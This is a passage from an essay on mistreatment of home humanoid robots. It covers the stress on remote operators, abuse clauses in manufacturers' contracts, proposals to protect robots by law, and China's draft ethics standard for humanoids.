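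Call centres give some idea of what remote operators may face. In a 2004 study by Alicia Grandey and colleagues, 198 call-centre employees reported verbal aggression from customers about ten times a day on average. Those who reported it more often were more emotionally exhausted. This is a correlation, and exhausted employees may also remember more of the abuse.

An operator also sees the abuse from the robot's point of view. In a virtual-reality experiment that Mel Slater and colleagues published in 2010, people saw a character slap a virtual girl. Their heart rates changed more if they had been looking through the girl's eyes than if they had watched from beside her. An operator may similarly flinch when a fist comes towards the cameras, even though she can't feel the blow.

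Operators may witness violence against people, as do content moderators, who review disturbing posts for social media companies. Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed 213 moderators and found more psychological distress among those who saw distressing material more often. The link was weaker for moderators with supportive colleagues. Operators will probably see such things far less often, but they will see them live, in a home they may have visited before.

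Blurring what a remote operator sees could cause problems. Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishnan tested ways to make reviewing easier for moderators at Google. Showing images in greyscale reduced their emotional impact, but fully blurring them made the work difficult. A robot's operator needs a clear view of much of the room to find plates and avoid a toddler. Blurring the people in the room could also stop her from noticing that one of them is hurt.

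The law gives operators some protection. Under American federal guidelines, an employer may be responsible when customers harass its staff if it knew or should have known about the harassment and failed to act. A federal appeals court applied a narrower rule in 2025. Since 2018, South Korea has required employers to protect customer service workers from abuse, including by letting them stop work if necessary.

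Blows to the robot are harder to classify. In *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel* (1967), the Texas Supreme Court held that snatching a plate from a man's hand was battery because the plate was so closely connected with his body. An operator could make a similar argument about the robot she is controlling, though it may be a thousand miles from her. Threats are easier to classify because they can be criminal at any distance.

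The company should first make sure that everyone present knows when a person is operating the robot. A guest or a six-year-old who hasn't learned the code won't understand a change in the colour of the ear rings. The robot could say, "Someone from 1X is operating me now and can see and hear you." GS Caltex, a South Korean oil company, tried something similar in 2017, when callers to its helpline heard an employee's relative introduce the person about to answer. GS Caltex reported that its employees felt much less stressed, though the trial was part of an advertising campaign. A reminder could also encourage a man who enjoys harassing a real woman, so operators need a way to leave the session.

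An operator should be able to end a session after one warning, or immediately after a threat or sexual harassment. She would bring the robot to a safe stop and hand control back to its software. The company could then suspend remote sessions for that customer and leave the robot's other functions on. The case for withdrawal is much stronger here than when only the robot is abused, because a worker is suffering the abuse. If the operator was bringing the grandmother her tablets, a colleague should take over or the company should phone the family's emergency contact.

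If the operator sees violence against a person, she needs to be able to reach a supervisor at once. She also needs the address of the house so that she can contact the emergency services there rather than in her own city. Her confidentiality agreement should not prevent this. She may mistake a wrestling match for an assault, especially through blurred video, but she can ask what is happening and judge the answer better than a detector can.

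Families cannot rely on remote operators to protect them, because the owner decides when sessions happen. A violent man can avoid booking one for an evening when he expects a fight.

### Abuse clauses in robot contracts

Some manufacturers' contracts already forbid abuse of their robots, though for reasons that have little to do with cruelty. Examples include 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) for a home robot, the Chinese company UBTECH's *Acceptable Use Policy (AUP) for Walker Tienkung Products* for research humanoids, and Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025) for an industrial robot that customers may not use freely at home.

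| Company | Rule on abuse | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1X | None in the pre-order terms | None in the pre-order terms |
| UBTECH | Whoever runs the robot must stop it and notify the company if they suspect misuse or abuse | A warning, suspension of the right to use the robot, or a claim for compensation |
| Boston Dynamics | Users must not subject the robot to abuse or misuse | No warranty cover for the damage, and repossession after a serious breach |

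UBTECH's and Boston Dynamics' contracts mention abuse alongside misuse but don't define it. Both contracts are mostly about safety, damage and intended use, so "abuse" probably means rough handling. A customer who spent an evening making the robot crawl and bark might not break either contract. UBTECH also promises to report suspected illegal conduct to the authorities, but kicking one's own robot would rarely be illegal.

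The pre-order terms restrict NEO to personal, domestic use and forbid buyers to resell it, but don't cover how to treat it. They leave the warranty to an order invitation and to terms of sale that customers see when they buy the robot. Warranties for household appliances often exclude damage from abuse, and NEO's may well too, so a buyer should check the terms of sale before paying $20,000.

Such an exclusion is fair in principle, since careful customers shouldn't have to pay for a robot that someone else threw down the stairs. But it gives the maker a financial interest in blaming the owner. If the robot reports every suspected blow to the maker, the maker could use a false alarm to refuse a repair. Owners should be able to see and dispute any record used against them. Insults should never affect the warranty, because they do no physical damage.

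### Proposals to protect robots by law

Kate Darling's 2012 proposal, modelled on animal abuse laws, would limit what people may do to robots they own. She suggested that lawmakers could define a social robot as one that has a body and a specified degree of autonomy, and is designed to interact socially with people and respond to mistreatment in a lifelike way.

Under the last part of the definition, a company could remove its robot from the law's protection by deleting the software that makes it whimper. That might suit Flattery, who wants robots to show few signs of feeling, but it would not help a girl who hears her father scream at the robot.

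The legal scholar Kamil Mamak makes a narrower proposal in *Should Violence Against Robots be Banned?* (2022). He would ban violence against robots in public, much as many places ban nudity or drinking in the street. The ban would protect public morality, so legislators could pass it without deciding whether robots have moral status. It might have applied to the people who destroyed hitchBOT, but it would not cover how owners treat robots at home.

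Extending a ban to private homes would be hard to justify on present evidence. Nobody has shown that mistreating a robot makes adults more violent. Legislators would also struggle to distinguish cruelty from rough play, repairs and testing. Because homes have few outside witnesses, the police would often depend on the robot's recordings, so every owner would be living with a device that could be used to incriminate them.

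Laws against animal cruelty influence what people consider acceptable even though they are hard to enforce indoors, and a law against mistreating robots could do the same. But an animal's suffering justifies some intrusion into the home. Without good evidence that robots suffer or that mistreating them endangers people, a law against it would reduce families' privacy for an uncertain benefit. Existing laws already cover assault, threats and damage to other people's property.

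### China's draft rules for humanoids

China is preparing detailed rules for humanoid robots, but they concern what robots do to people. On 2 December 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory ethics standard, one of nine planned for humanoid robots. The public had from 3 to 9 December to comment (Stan, 2026, *Humanoid robot ethics standard*). It would cover robots that work closely with people, for example in home care and childcare.

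周 and 张 (2026) list the proposed standard's main requirements in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua. Robots would have to identify themselves as robots whenever they are on, and could not encourage users to become emotionally dependent on them. Users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact, and could turn off a robot's emotional mode with one click. Companies would have to encrypt biometric data, delete stored data within set periods and give each robot an identifier that nobody can alter. Stan explains that the identifier is meant to let investigators trace an ethics incident to whoever is responsible.

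The proposal follows a debate about companion robots. On 30 June UBTECH unveiled the U1, a series of lifelike humanoids in male and female versions, starting at 119,800 yuan ($17,622). *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (于, 2026) reports that customers had pre-ordered more than 13,000 by early July. UBTECH insisted that the robots were "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". On 4 July two industry associations called on companies to build safety and ethics into their products, protect users' privacy and prevent injuries to users, according to National Business Daily's *规范引导情感陪伴人形机器人健康发展 两协会联合倡议* (2026).

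Neither the associations' appeal nor the published outline of the standard restricts how owners treat their robots, but some of the requirements would affect how a robot can respond to mistreatment. Robots would need automatic safeguards in private settings, which could prevent them from recording abuse in a bedroom or bathroom. If a company relied on a sad face or an angry voice to discourage violence, the owner could presumably turn that feature off with one click.

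The requirement that robots identify themselves should also cover remote control. A humanoid that keeps reminding people it is a robot could mislead them while an employee is watching through its cameras. During those sessions, it should also tell them that a person is watching.
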